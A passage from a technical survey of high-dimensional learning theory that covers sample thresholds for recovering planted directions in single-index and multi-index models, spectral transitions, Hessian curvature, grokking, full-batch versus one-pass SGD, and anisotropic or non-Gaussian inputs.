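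overlap² ≈ (1 − σ⁴d/(n‖μ‖⁴)) · ‖μ‖²/(‖μ‖² + σ²d/n).

The second factor is the squared overlap that averaging achieves with labels, and the first is the reduction from not having them. With a signal of length 3 in 10,000 dimensions and σ = 1, a thousand unlabelled examples give an overlap of 0.64, against 0.69 with labels. A hundred labelled examples give 0.29, but a hundred unlabelled ones give zero because they fall below the threshold of 123. Labels remove the threshold, so the overlap grows smoothly with the number of examples, but they hardly change the number needed for a good estimate.

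The transition also occurs in the weights of a network. Ba and colleagues found that one large gradient step can push a singular value out of the random bulk. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (Park, Bocchi and colleagues, 2026) follows the process over many steps. In its solvable case, a linear network learns a target matrix with a single direction from unlimited data. A step of size ε shrinks the random initial weights by a factor of 1 − ε and moves the network towards the target. For a d × d matrix whose initial entries have variance 1/d, the paper's formula predicts the transition when the initial weights have shrunk by half, which takes seven steps at ε = 0.1. Because the data are unlimited, this threshold is on training time, not the number of samples.

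### Three thresholds for n/d

The single-index model, y = g(⟨x, θ*⟩), has three thresholds for the ratio δ = n/d. Above the information-theoretic threshold δ_IT, some method, however slow, achieves weak recovery. Above the algorithmic threshold δ_alg, a known polynomial-time method achieves it, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method does below this threshold. Above the network threshold δ_NN, gradient descent on a particular network achieves it from a random start. The first two thresholds depend only on how the labels are generated from the inputs. The third also depends on the network's activation, loss, step size and initial weights.

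The thresholds are positive and finite mainly for link functions with a generative exponent of 2, such as most even functions. When the exponent is 1, averaging suitably transformed labels gives some overlap at any positive δ. When it is above 2, no known efficient method succeeds at any fixed δ.

Writing z for ⟨x, θ*⟩, the algorithmic threshold for an even link function is given by

1/δ_alg = E[(E[z² − 1 | y])²].

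The inner average measures how much information a label carries about z². If the labels carry no information about z², the right-hand side is zero and the threshold is infinite. In phase retrieval without noise, y = z², so the label determines z² and the right-hand side is E[(z² − 1)²] = 2, which gives δ_alg = 1/2. The information-theoretic threshold is also 1/2, so this problem has no gap between what is possible and what efficient algorithms can achieve.

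An efficient spectral method reaches this threshold by computing the leading eigenvector of (1/n) Σ T(y_i) x_i x_iᵀ, where the function T rescales the labels. This matrix has its own BBP transition, and Mondelli and Montanari worked out in 2019 which T makes the transition occur at the smallest δ.

Gradient descent does much worse from a random start. Montanari and Wang trained a single neuron on this problem with the GeLU activation, a smooth relative of ReLU, in 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions. They used the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, and ran up to 1,000 full-batch steps. For each setting, they counted how many of 60 runs reached an overlap of 0.5. They repeated the experiment with the activation 9(1 − exp(−z²/9)), which behaves like z² near zero and levels off at 9.

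| Method | n/d needed | Examples at d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method | 0.5 | 500 |
| Best known efficient method | 0.5 | 500 |
| GeLU neuron, started from the best spectral estimate | about 1.2 | 1,200 |
| Levelled-off quadratic neuron, random start | about 3.6 | 3,600 |
| GeLU neuron, random start | about 6.0 | 6,000 |

For both activations, the success rate jumped from near zero to near one around the predicted value. Spectral initialization removes most of the gap, so most of the extra data is needed to leave the random starting point.

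### How curvature reveals the direction

Montanari and Wang explain the threshold of 6 by dividing training into two stages. They allow several planted directions, which they call easy or hard. A direction is hard if the input's component along it averages to zero given the label and the components along all the other planted directions. For example, if the label is a typical function of z₁ and z₂ that does not change when the two are swapped, the sum z₁ + z₂ is easy and the difference z₁ − z₂ is hard.

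Gradient descent can learn the easy directions within a constant number of steps at any positive δ. Montanari and Wang prove that the weights remain asymptotically perpendicular to the hard directions after any constant number of steps. In phase retrieval, the only planted direction is hard because θ* and −θ* produce the same labels.

In the second stage the gradient is small, and the curvature of the loss determines where training goes. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. An eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue is a direction in which the loss curves downwards, so gradient descent moves away from its current position along it at a growing rate. For a single neuron with activation h and responses u_i = ⟨w, x_i⟩, the Hessian is

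H = (1/n) Σ ω_i x_i x_iᵀ, with ω_i = ℓ″·h′(u_i)² + ℓ′·h″(u_i),

where ℓ′ and ℓ″ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the neuron's output.

The weight ω_i can be negative only through its second term. This happens when the output is too low, so that ℓ′ is negative, and the activation curves upwards. In phase retrieval, the output is too low mostly for examples with large labels, whose inputs have a large component along θ*. The negative weights therefore fall mostly on these inputs, and the loss curves downwards more along θ* than in other directions. When δ, the number of examples per dimension, is small, the random spread of the other eigenvalues hides this effect. Above a threshold value of δ, one negative eigenvalue separates from the bulk, and its eigenvector has a positive overlap with θ*. This is a BBP transition at the lower end of the spectrum.

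The form of H also explains why the network needs more data than the best spectral method. Both use an extreme eigenvector of a weighted sum of the matrices x_i x_iᵀ. In the spectral method, the weights can be chosen so that the transition occurs with as little data as possible. In H, the activation, the loss and the course of training determine the weights, which Montanari and Wang show are generally not optimal.

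The threshold also rises during training. For the GeLU neuron it goes from 4.35 at the random start to 5.85 after ten steps, and for the levelled-off quadratic it goes from 2.0 to 3.2. The early steps make the planted direction harder to detect, probably because the neuron partly fits the training labels and its errors become less informative about θ*. Montanari and Wang computed these values for about 25 steps by simulating the equations that describe training in the limit of large n and d. They then extrapolated to many steps with a fitted curve, which gave a threshold of 6.05 for GeLU.

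### What is proved about the mechanism

The difficult part of the proof is that after a few steps of full-batch training, the weights ω_i depend on the same data as the Hessian, while standard results on random matrices assume that the weights are independent of the inputs. Montanari and Wang use the fact that each gradient step involves the data only through a few linear combinations of the inputs. Once these combinations are fixed, the rest of the data is still independent Gaussian noise. The Hessian is then a matrix with independent noise plus a correction whose rank does not grow with d. This correction leaves the bulk of the eigenvalues unchanged and can only add isolated ones, whose positions can be computed from a small determinant.

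This argument gives a theorem for the Hessian after any fixed number of steps, as n and d tend to infinity. But the overlap starts at 1/√d, and if it grows by a constant factor per step, it takes about log d steps to reach order one. The theorem does not cover that many steps, so the claim that gradient descent succeeds exactly when δ exceeds δ_NN is a hypothesis, which the simulations support.

The two stages overlap in the simulations, because log d is only about 8 in 4,000 dimensions and the threshold is still moving after eight steps. Montanari and Wang note that learning may then occur at a smaller δ than the limit predicts. *Overparametrization bends the landscape* (Annesi, Bocchi and Cammarota, 2025) describes the same effect for gradient flow. The effective threshold there depends on both the dynamics and the Hessian at the starting point, and it changes slowly with the dimension.

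Before the theorem was proved, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2020) and Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota (2025) had used methods from statistical physics to conclude that curvature drives recovery in phase retrieval. They assumed that training settles in a particular kind of state and calculated the Hessian's spectrum there. Montanari and Wang consider this picture right but note that the assumption is not exact in general. *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes* (2026) extends the physics calculation from points perpendicular to θ* to points that already overlap with it.

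The theorem requires Gaussian inputs, a smooth activation and a loss with bounded slope and curvature, such as the Huber loss. It covers single neurons and very wide networks. In a very wide network, the Hessian splits into one block per neuron, with an error that shrinks like one over the width, and the network's threshold is the smallest of the neurons' thresholds. Networks with a moderate number of neurons are still an open problem.

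### Why generalisation can come late

The two stages produce grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and generalises only much later. Power, Burda and colleagues described it in 2022 for small algorithmic datasets. In phase retrieval, the neuron cannot gain appreciable overlap with θ* during the first stage, but with a few examples per dimension it can still partly fit the training labels. The training loss therefore falls while the test loss stays flat. Meanwhile the overlap grows by a roughly constant factor per step, which has no visible effect until it approaches order one. The test loss then drops quickly.

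Montanari and Wang observed this with a GeLU neuron in 5,000 dimensions, where the predicted threshold is 6.

| n/d | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 5 | The overlap stays near zero throughout |
| 10 | The overlap rises after about 300 steps |
| 15 | The overlap rises after about 100 steps |
| 50 | The neuron learns quickly, with almost no gap between training and test loss |

The delay grows near the threshold because the negative eigenvalue barely separates from the bulk, so the motion along θ* is slow. Far above the threshold, there are too many examples for the neuron to fit each label individually, and no gap opens. In a further run at n/d = 17.5, the training and test losses both settled at about 0.6. They stayed above zero because a single GeLU neuron responds strongly to only one sign of its input, so it cannot reproduce z² even when it points exactly along θ*.

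In the two-patch classification models, by contrast, a network with a steep activation that memorised the noise kept a high test loss throughout the training time covered by the theorems. In phase retrieval above the threshold, the partly fitted neuron sits at a saddle point, and one of the directions in which the loss decreases is close to θ*. The explanation also implies that longer training cannot help below δ_NN, and the run at n/d = 5 is consistent with this. The evidence comes from Gaussian inputs and a known planted direction, so it does not show that grokking on algorithmic tasks has the same cause.

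### Does reusing all the data remove the logarithm?

One-pass SGD needs about d log d samples when the information exponent is 2, so it fails at every fixed δ. PCA shows the contrast with full-batch methods most cleanly. Oja's algorithm is a one-pass version of PCA that updates its estimate with

w ← w + (s/d)·⟨x, w⟩·x

for each new example and then rescales w to length one. While the overlap is small, each example multiplies it on average by 1 + s(λ − s/2)/d. The overlap has to grow by a factor of about √d, which takes

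n = d log d / (s(2λ − s))

examples. Dey proves that this is the exact threshold. Below it the overlap tends to zero, and above it the overlap tends to a fixed value less than one.

The threshold is lowest at step size s = λ, where it equals d log d/λ². PCA on the stored data needs d/λ² examples, so Oja's algorithm, which uses each example once, needs log d times as many. For a spike of λ = 1.5 in 500 dimensions, the formulas give about 1,400 examples for Oja's algorithm and 220 for PCA. At s = λ, Oja's overlap levels off at 1/√(2 + λ), or 0.53 in this example, however many more examples arrive. A smaller step raises the final overlap but lengthens the search, and a step size above 2λ prevents learning.

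Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, asked whether full-batch training removes the logarithm in phase retrieval. The two-step reuse described in the previous section cannot remove it when the link function is even, so any saving has to come from many passes over the data.

Their first result is negative. With the activation z² and the correlation loss, the gradient on the full data set is −A·w, where A = (2/n) Σ y_i x_i x_iᵀ. Small gradient steps on the sphere therefore amount to power iteration and converge to the leading eigenvector of A. The expectation of A has eigenvalue 2E[z⁴] = 6 along θ* and 2E[z²] = 2 in every direction orthogonal to θ*, so with enough data the leading eigenvector is close to θ*.

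A single extreme example can prevent gradient descent from recovering the planted direction. The largest of n labels is about 2 log n, and its input has a squared length of about d. This example adds roughly 4d·log n/n to the eigenvalue of 2 in the direction of its input, and the sum exceeds 6 when n is below d·log n. In 10,000 dimensions, this threshold is about 117,000 examples, or 12d. With fewer examples, the weights turn towards that input, which is a form of memorisation. Kovačević and colleagues prove that the final overlap tends to zero whenever n is much smaller than d log d. In their simulations, the value of n/d needed for a given overlap grew in proportion to log d.

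The remedy is to limit the influence of large values. Kovačević and colleagues replace z² with a function that equals z² while z² is below a constant M and levels off beyond it. They make the change in the network and also in the link function that generates the labels. With n at least CM⁴d, where C is a constant, full-batch training then reaches an overlap of at least

1 − C·(e^(−M/2) + (d/n)^(1/5)).

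The gradient is still a matrix times w, but the matrix now changes with w. The proof shows that, for all w at once, its leading eigenvalue stays close to 6, the next stays close to 2, and the leading eigenvector stays close to θ*. The only stable stationary points are therefore close to ±θ*. One-pass SGD on the same truncated problem still needs d log d samples because the information exponent is still 2. In Montanari and Wang, the Huber loss has a similar effect to truncation because it bounds the weight of any single example in the Hessian.

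The first theorem does not bound the training time, and the overlap stays below one at any fixed n/d. A second theorem, for gradient descent on the squared loss, bounds the time and proves exact recovery. The weights start at a random point at distance d^(−15) from zero, where the network's outputs are negligible and training is again power iteration. Each step multiplies the component along θ* by about 1 + 6η and the other components by about 1 + 2η, so the weights turn towards θ* long before they reach a noticeable length. After at most order (log d)/η steps, the distance to θ* (or −θ*) shrinks by a constant factor per step. The weights therefore converge exactly to θ* or −θ* with n proportional to d, which is possible because the labels contain no noise.

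Simulations with n = 10d and M = 8 confirmed that the number of steps grows like log d. The theorem is much weaker at realistic sizes. At M = 8 the factor M⁴ is about 4,100, whereas log d is about 9 in 10,000 dimensions, so the proved bound improves on d log d only in dimensions too large to matter. The practical case for full-batch training therefore rests on the simulations. The logarithm is also no larger than the constants that separate efficient methods. At d = 10,000 it adds a factor of about 9, while starting a GeLU neuron at random instead of using the best spectral method adds a factor of 12.

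### Noisy labels separate what is possible from what is efficient

In noiseless phase retrieval δ_IT and δ_alg coincide, but they can differ when the labels are noisy. Suppose the labels are y = √r·g(z) + ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise and r measures the strength of the signal in the labels. Defilippis, Krzakala, Loureiro and Maillard analyse this model for even link functions in *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*. They define the noise sensitivity exponent β* as the smallest positive integer β for which E[g(z)^β·(z² − 1)] is nonzero. They prove that as r tends to zero, δ_IT grows like 1/r whatever the link function, while δ_alg grows like 1/r^β*.

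The exponent follows from the formula for δ_alg. When the signal is weak, a label shifts the likely values of z only slightly, and this shift can be expanded in powers of √r. The term of order β contains r^(β/2) multiplied by the average of g(z)^β·(z² − 1). The terms before β* vanish, so E[z² − 1 | y] is of order r^(β*/2). The formula squares this quantity, so 1/δ_alg is of order r^β*.

For g(z) = z², the average of z²(z² − 1) is 2, so β* = 1, and making the signal ten times weaker multiplies both thresholds by about ten. For the fourth Hermite polynomial, z⁴ − 6z² + 3, the first average is zero and the second is not, so β* = 2. A signal ten times weaker still requires only about ten times as many examples in principle, but efficient methods need a hundred times as many. The generative exponent is 2 for both link functions, so it doesn't distinguish them.

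Larger values of β* are rare. Defilippis and colleagues show that β* is at most 2 for every polynomial of degree below 20, and they had to construct special functions to obtain 3 or 4. When the generative exponent exceeds 2, as it does for z²·exp(−z²), β* is infinite.

The same exponent appears without any label noise if the target has many planted directions. Suppose the label is (1/√p) Σ g(⟨w_k, x⟩), a sum over p hidden neurons. When a method tries to learn one neuron, the other p − 1 act like Gaussian noise, and the signal strength r is about 1/p. For even g, Defilippis and colleagues prove that efficient recovery of the hidden neurons requires n/d of order p^β*. Their non-rigorous, physics-based calculations for general g indicate that n/d of order p is enough in principle. With β* = 2 and 100 hidden neurons, the two sample sizes differ by a factor of about 100.

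These results take d to infinity first, and only then make the signal weak or the target wide. The efficient method in them is approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm that is optimal among methods based on first-order updates. It is less clear how label noise changes the third threshold, the one for gradient descent on a network. Montanari and Wang's formulas allow label noise, but they computed thresholds for phase retrieval only for noiseless data.

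## When does structure in the inputs make the direction easier to find?

Nearly every threshold so far assumes that the noise has the same variance in every direction. Real inputs vary more in some directions than in others. In a collection of photographs, for example, overall brightness accounts for much of the variation. Such differences in variance can make a planted direction much easier to find if the inputs vary strongly along it, or much harder if they vary strongly along other directions.

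### More variance along the planted direction

Suppose the inputs to the single-index model have the spiked covariance matrix of the previous section, and the spike lies along θ*, so the matrix is I + λθ*θ*ᵀ. The label is y = g(⟨x, θ*⟩/√(1 + λ)), where the division keeps the argument of g standard Gaussian. Without it, the spike would also change the link function and possibly its information exponent.

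The Hermite calculation for SGD depends on the correlation between ⟨w, x⟩ and ⟨θ*, x⟩, which we can call the projection overlap. With equal variances it is the ordinary overlap m. With the spike, and a weight vector of length one, it becomes

ρ = m·√(1 + λ) / √(1 + λm²).

At a random start, m is about 1/√d, so ρ is about √((1 + λ)/d) as long as λ is well below d. With d = 10,000, raising λ from 0 to 99 raises the initial projection overlap ρ from about 0.01 to about 0.1, the same value as with d = 100 and λ = 0.

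A heuristic calculation gives the effect on the sample count. If we absorb constants and the factor 1 + λ into the step size η, the projection overlap follows the same drift and random kicks as the ordinary overlap does with equal variances, but from a higher starting value ρ₀. For k ≥ 3 the escape time is 1/(ηρ₀^(k−2)) steps, and keeping the accumulated kicks below ρ₀ limits η to about ρ₀^k. The number of samples is therefore

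ρ₀^(−2(k−1)) = (d/(1 + λ))^(k−1).

So d/(1 + λ) acts as the dimension during the search phase. In the example with k = 3, the count falls from 100 million to 10,000. The calculation ignores changes in the length of the weights and any part of the loss other than the correlation with the labels, and both can matter.

### What theorems say about the spike

*Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data* proves this count for ordinary SGD, up to a slowly growing factor. Its general result replaces d with an effective dimension, the total variance of the inputs divided by the variance along θ*. For k ≥ 3, the sample count is the effective dimension times ρ₀^(−2(k−2)). For the spike, the effective dimension is (d + λ)/(1 + λ), or 101 in the example. The theorem guarantees weak recovery for a ReLU neuron trained on the correlation loss, assuming a bounded link function, a positive starting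 overlap, and a variance along θ* that is within a constant factor of the largest variance in any direction.

The paper's simulation used the link function z² − 1 in 1,000 dimensions with 40,000 samples. Learning was much faster with λ = 6 than with λ = 0. For this link function, the starting overlap affects the length of the search only logarithmically, so the simulation confirms that a larger λ speeds up learning but hardly tests the power law.

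The choice of loss matters more here than it does with equal variances. In *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data*, Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and colleagues (2023) analyzed a ReLU neuron with unit-length weights, trained on the squared loss with unlimited data. They proved that for k > 2 the overlap stays of order 1/√d however long training runs, even though the spike points exactly along θ*. This holds for any λ between a constant and about d^((k−2)/(k−1)).

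The squared loss includes half the neuron's average squared output, which grows as the weights turn towards a high-variance direction, so this term pushes the weights away from θ*. If we scale the inputs so that the variance along θ* is 1, the push is about m/2, while the pull from the labels is of order (√λ·m)^(k−1). At m = 1/√d, the pull is larger only if λ exceeds d^((k−2)/(k−1)), the same limit as in the theorem. For k = 3 in 10,000 dimensions, the limit is λ = 100, so the example above is right at the limit.

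Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues remove the push by dividing the neuron's input by its standard deviation, much as batch normalisation does. The correlation loss has no squared output, so SGD on it avoids the problem. The table compares the proved sample counts for a spike of size λ = d^r along θ*, omitting logarithms and slowly growing factors.

| Training | Samples | k = 3, no spike | k = 3, λ = √d |
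|---|---|---|---|
| SGD on the correlation loss | d^((k−1)(1−r)) | d² | d |
| Normalised full-batch gradient flow | d^(1+2r+(k−1)(1−r)) | d³ | d³ |
| The same with preconditioning | d^(1+(k−1)(1−r)) | d³ | d² |

Preconditioning multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the estimated covariance matrix, which removes the factor d^(2r), the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest variance. The full-batch counts have an extra factor of d because the proof controls the estimation error for all weight vectors at once. All three are upper bounds, so the differences may come from the proofs rather than the algorithms.

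In *Learning in the Presence of Low-dimensional Structure*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2023) fixed n/d and asked how large r must be for a spike of order d^r. For a polynomial link function of degree p, kernel ridge regression succeeds exactly when r ≥ 1 − 1/p. For a two-layer network trained by gradient descent, r > 1 − 1/k is enough, where k is the link function's information exponent. The link function z³ has p = 3 and k = 1, so the kernel method needs a spike of order d^(2/3), or about 460 in 10,000 dimensions. For the network, a spike that grows as any positive power of d is enough.

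A single gradient step gives the same exponent for the network. The averaged gradient has a component of about √λ·ρ₀^(k−1) along θ* and noise of length √(d/n), which is constant in this regime. The component along θ* is larger than the noise once λ^k exceeds d^(k−1), which requires r above 2/3 for k = 3. More steps can do better, since the SGD bound in the table reaches order d samples at r = 1/2 for the same k.

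### A spike that points only partly the right way

Suppose the high-variance direction v has a cosine of a with θ*. A random weight vector then starts with a projection overlap of order

(1 + λa) / √(d·(1 + λa²)).

If λa is below one, the spike doesn't help. If λa² is above one, the starting value is about √(λ/d) regardless of the angle. With λ = 99 and d = 10,000, a typical start is 0.014 for a cosine of 0.01 (below both thresholds), 0.046 for a cosine of 0.05 (between them), and 0.099 for a cosine of 0.5 (above both). A spike 60 degrees away from θ* improves the start about as much as a perfectly aligned one. The theorems of Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues have the same three regimes.

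However, a neuron can have a high projection overlap without pointing along θ*. A neuron that points exactly along this 60-degree spike has a projection overlap of 0.985 and an ordinary overlap of 0.5. It predicts nearly as well as the true direction because the inputs vary so little in other directions.

Unlabelled inputs can also supply the starting point for training. PCA finds the spike once λ² exceeds d/n, a threshold called the BBP transition. In the example, PCA on 200 unlabelled inputs gives a direction whose overlap with v is about 0.81. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues calculate that, once λa² is at least of order one, preconditioned training started exactly at v needs a number of labelled examples close to linear in d.

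### Variance in uninformative directions

Now suppose the inputs have a variance of 100 in 1,000 of the 10,000 dimensions and a variance of 1 in the rest, and θ* is among the low-variance directions. The total variance and the effective dimension are both 109,000, and a random start has a projection overlap of 0.003. By the same heuristic, SGD on a link function with k = 3 needs about 120 times as many samples as with equal variances. The SGD theorem does not cover this case when the variance gap grows with d, because the planted direction then has too little of the variance.

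The classification model behaves similarly. When the classifier is the average of the y_i x_i, a new example's noise produces interference of size √(tr(Σ²)/n), where Σ is the noise covariance and tr(Σ²) is the sum of the squared variances. Learning therefore requires n‖μ‖⁴ to exceed tr(Σ²), which is σ⁴d when all d variances equal σ². Suppose the noise in 10,000 dimensions has variance 100 in each of 100 directions orthogonal to μ and none elsewhere, instead of variance 1 in every direction. The noise vectors still have length about 100, so a signal of length 3 has the same SNR of 0.03, but the sample size at the crossover rises from 123 to about 12,300.

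A classifier that fits the training labels exactly can partly cancel a few strong noise directions, but this has a drawback. Liu and Xia (2026), in *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion*, analyse this for linear classifiers trained on each of two input sources alone and on both joined into one longer vector. Each classifier is the shortest weight vector whose output equals the label, +1 or −1, on every training example. The labels come from the same underlying score in all three cases.

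They describe the trained classifier with two quantities. Let the informative direction have variance v, and let k be the number of uninformative directions strong enough to stand out. The remaining uninformative directions have total variance S, and R is S² divided by the sum of their squared variances, which measures how many directions share that variance. Then

survival s = nv/(S + nv), contamination V = k/n + n/R.

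Survival, s, is the share of the signal that remains in the weights after the classifier has used other directions to fit the labels. Contamination, V, is the squared size of the interference on new data. When k is small compared with n, overfitting is benign exactly when V/s² tends to zero. With equal variances σ² and a weak signal, V/s² is σ⁴d/(nv²). This is the inverse of the familiar ratio n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d), with v in place of ‖μ‖².

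Joining two inputs can combine their weaknesses. In one construction, the first input has n⁴ very weak uninformative directions and the second has about √n very strong ones. The table gives the values at n = 10,000, up to constants.

| Input | Survival s | Interference √V | Interference relative to signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| Second | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Both joined | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1,000 |

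When the two inputs are joined, the weak directions of the first fit the labels and leave little weight on the signal. The strong directions of the second add interference that overwhelms the remaining signal. In simulations with up to 15,000 examples, the excess error fell towards zero for each input alone but stayed near 0.40 for the joined input.

Joining two sources can't make the best possible classifier worse, because the joined input contains all the information in both. Liu and Xia therefore distinguish the population signal-to-noise ratio from an effective ratio, s²/V, which measures what training leaves in the weights. The effective ratio can fall while the population ratio rises. Joining can also help training, since two inputs that each lead to harmful overfitting alone can lead to benign overfitting together. These results are for linear classifiers with variances chosen to grow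 or shrink with n, so they prove that the effect exists but don't show how often it occurs in practice.

### Several hidden directions

When a label depends on several planted directions, learning one of them can make the next easier to find. Take y = z₁ + z₁z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the projections onto two perpendicular directions. The average of y·z₂ is zero, so a neuron at a random start has no constant pull towards the second direction. A ReLU neuron that has learned the first direction responds only when z₁ is positive. If the other examples are counted as zero, the average of y·z₂ is about 0.4, and the search for the second direction then proceeds as for information exponent 1. Theorists call targets that build up in this way staircases.

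A group of directions can also become easier to separate once training has found the subspace they span. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models* (Ren and Lee, 2025) studies a sum of P identical link functions along perpendicular directions. Each link function has a second-order Hermite term and terms of order L ≥ 3 and higher. The second-order terms determine only the subspace, because their sum stays the same when the directions are rotated within it. Once a neuron lies in the subspace, its typical overlap with each direction is 1/√P instead of 1/√d, and the higher-order terms can then pull it towards one of them. One-pass SGD needs about d·P^(L−1) samples in total, compared with P·d^(L−1) without the second-order terms. For d = 10,000, P = 100 and L = 4, that is about 10¹⁰ samples instead of 10¹⁴.

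SGD finds directions of unequal strength at different times, the strongest first. In *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) give the p-th direction a coefficient a_p and use an even link function with information exponent k > 2. The coefficient multiplies the drift, so the escape time for that direction is about d^(k/2−1)/(η·a_p). They prove that the overlap with that direction stays negligible until just before this time and is close to one just after it.

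If a_p is proportional to 1/p, the tenth direction takes ten times as long to learn as the first and contributes a hundredth as much to the squared error. The error left after time t then falls like 1/t until the network runs out of neurons. The network learns each direction abruptly, but the total loss follows a smooth power law, as it does in the training of large networks. The proof relies on the squared loss, which removes each learned direction from the remaining error so the other neurons can learn the rest.

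### Inputs that are not Gaussian

Gaussian inputs with equal variances have no preferred direction, and part of the theory needs only this symmetry. *Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition* (Joshi, Koubbi and colleagues, 2025) derives sample and runtime bounds for every rotation-invariant input distribution. For some of these distributions, though not the Gaussian, the most sample-efficient algorithm is not the fastest.

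Their analysis also explains why plain SGD uses more samples than smoothed SGD. The length of a Gaussian input hardly varies and contains no information about θ*, but the fastest methods depend on it. SGD behaves almost the same if we replace each input by its direction alone. For a generative exponent of 3 in 1,000 dimensions, methods that use the length need about 30 million operations. Without the length, SGD needs about a billion, and the method that uses as few samples as smoothed SGD needs about a trillion. These figures leave out constant and logarithmic factors.

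The same sample counts hold for inputs without rotational symmetry, but under stronger conditions. In *On Single Index Models Beyond Gaussian Data*, Bruna, Pillaud-Vivien and Zweig (2023) showed that one-pass SGD keeps the d^(k−1) rate if the pull towards θ* grows at least like (m − b/√d)^(k−1) for some constant b and m starts far enough above b/√d. For inputs with only approximate symmetry, their guarantee covers information exponents of 1 and 2.

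Gheissari and Jagannath (2025), in *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent*, consider inputs with independent coordinates from any distribution with mean zero, variance one and enough finite moments. Over a number of steps proportional to d, the overlaps follow the same differential equation as for Gaussian inputs. This requires the starting weights and the planted direction to be spread over many coordinates, so that every relevant projection is a sum of many small terms and therefore approximately Gaussian.

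The condition on the planted direction is necessary. If every coordinate is +1 or −1 and θ* lies along a coordinate axis, then ⟨x, θ*⟩² equals 1 for every input, so the phase retrieval labels contain no information about which axis it is. Gheissari and Jagannath also prove that coordinate-aligned starting weights can change the dynamics in phase retrieval.

They also show that random fluctuations around a stationary point depend on the input distribution even when all the vectors are spread out. For an information exponent of 2 or more, the search begins at such a point, the equator. The differential equation therefore carries over to non-Gaussian inputs once the overlap is of order one, but it does not determine how the search behaves.

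Some methods do recover planted directions from inputs with ±1 coordinates. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (Zhu, Davis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a procedure that fits a kernel method to the data, takes the gradient of the fitted function at each training input, multiplies it by its own transpose, and averages the resulting matrices. The leading eigenvectors of this average span the planted directions. If the part of the target up to degree 2 involves every planted direction, slightly more than d² samples are enough to recover them, even when the target has degree 4 and the kernel method would need about d⁴ samples to predict it accurately. The guarantee again requires that no single coordinate carries much of the planted subspace.
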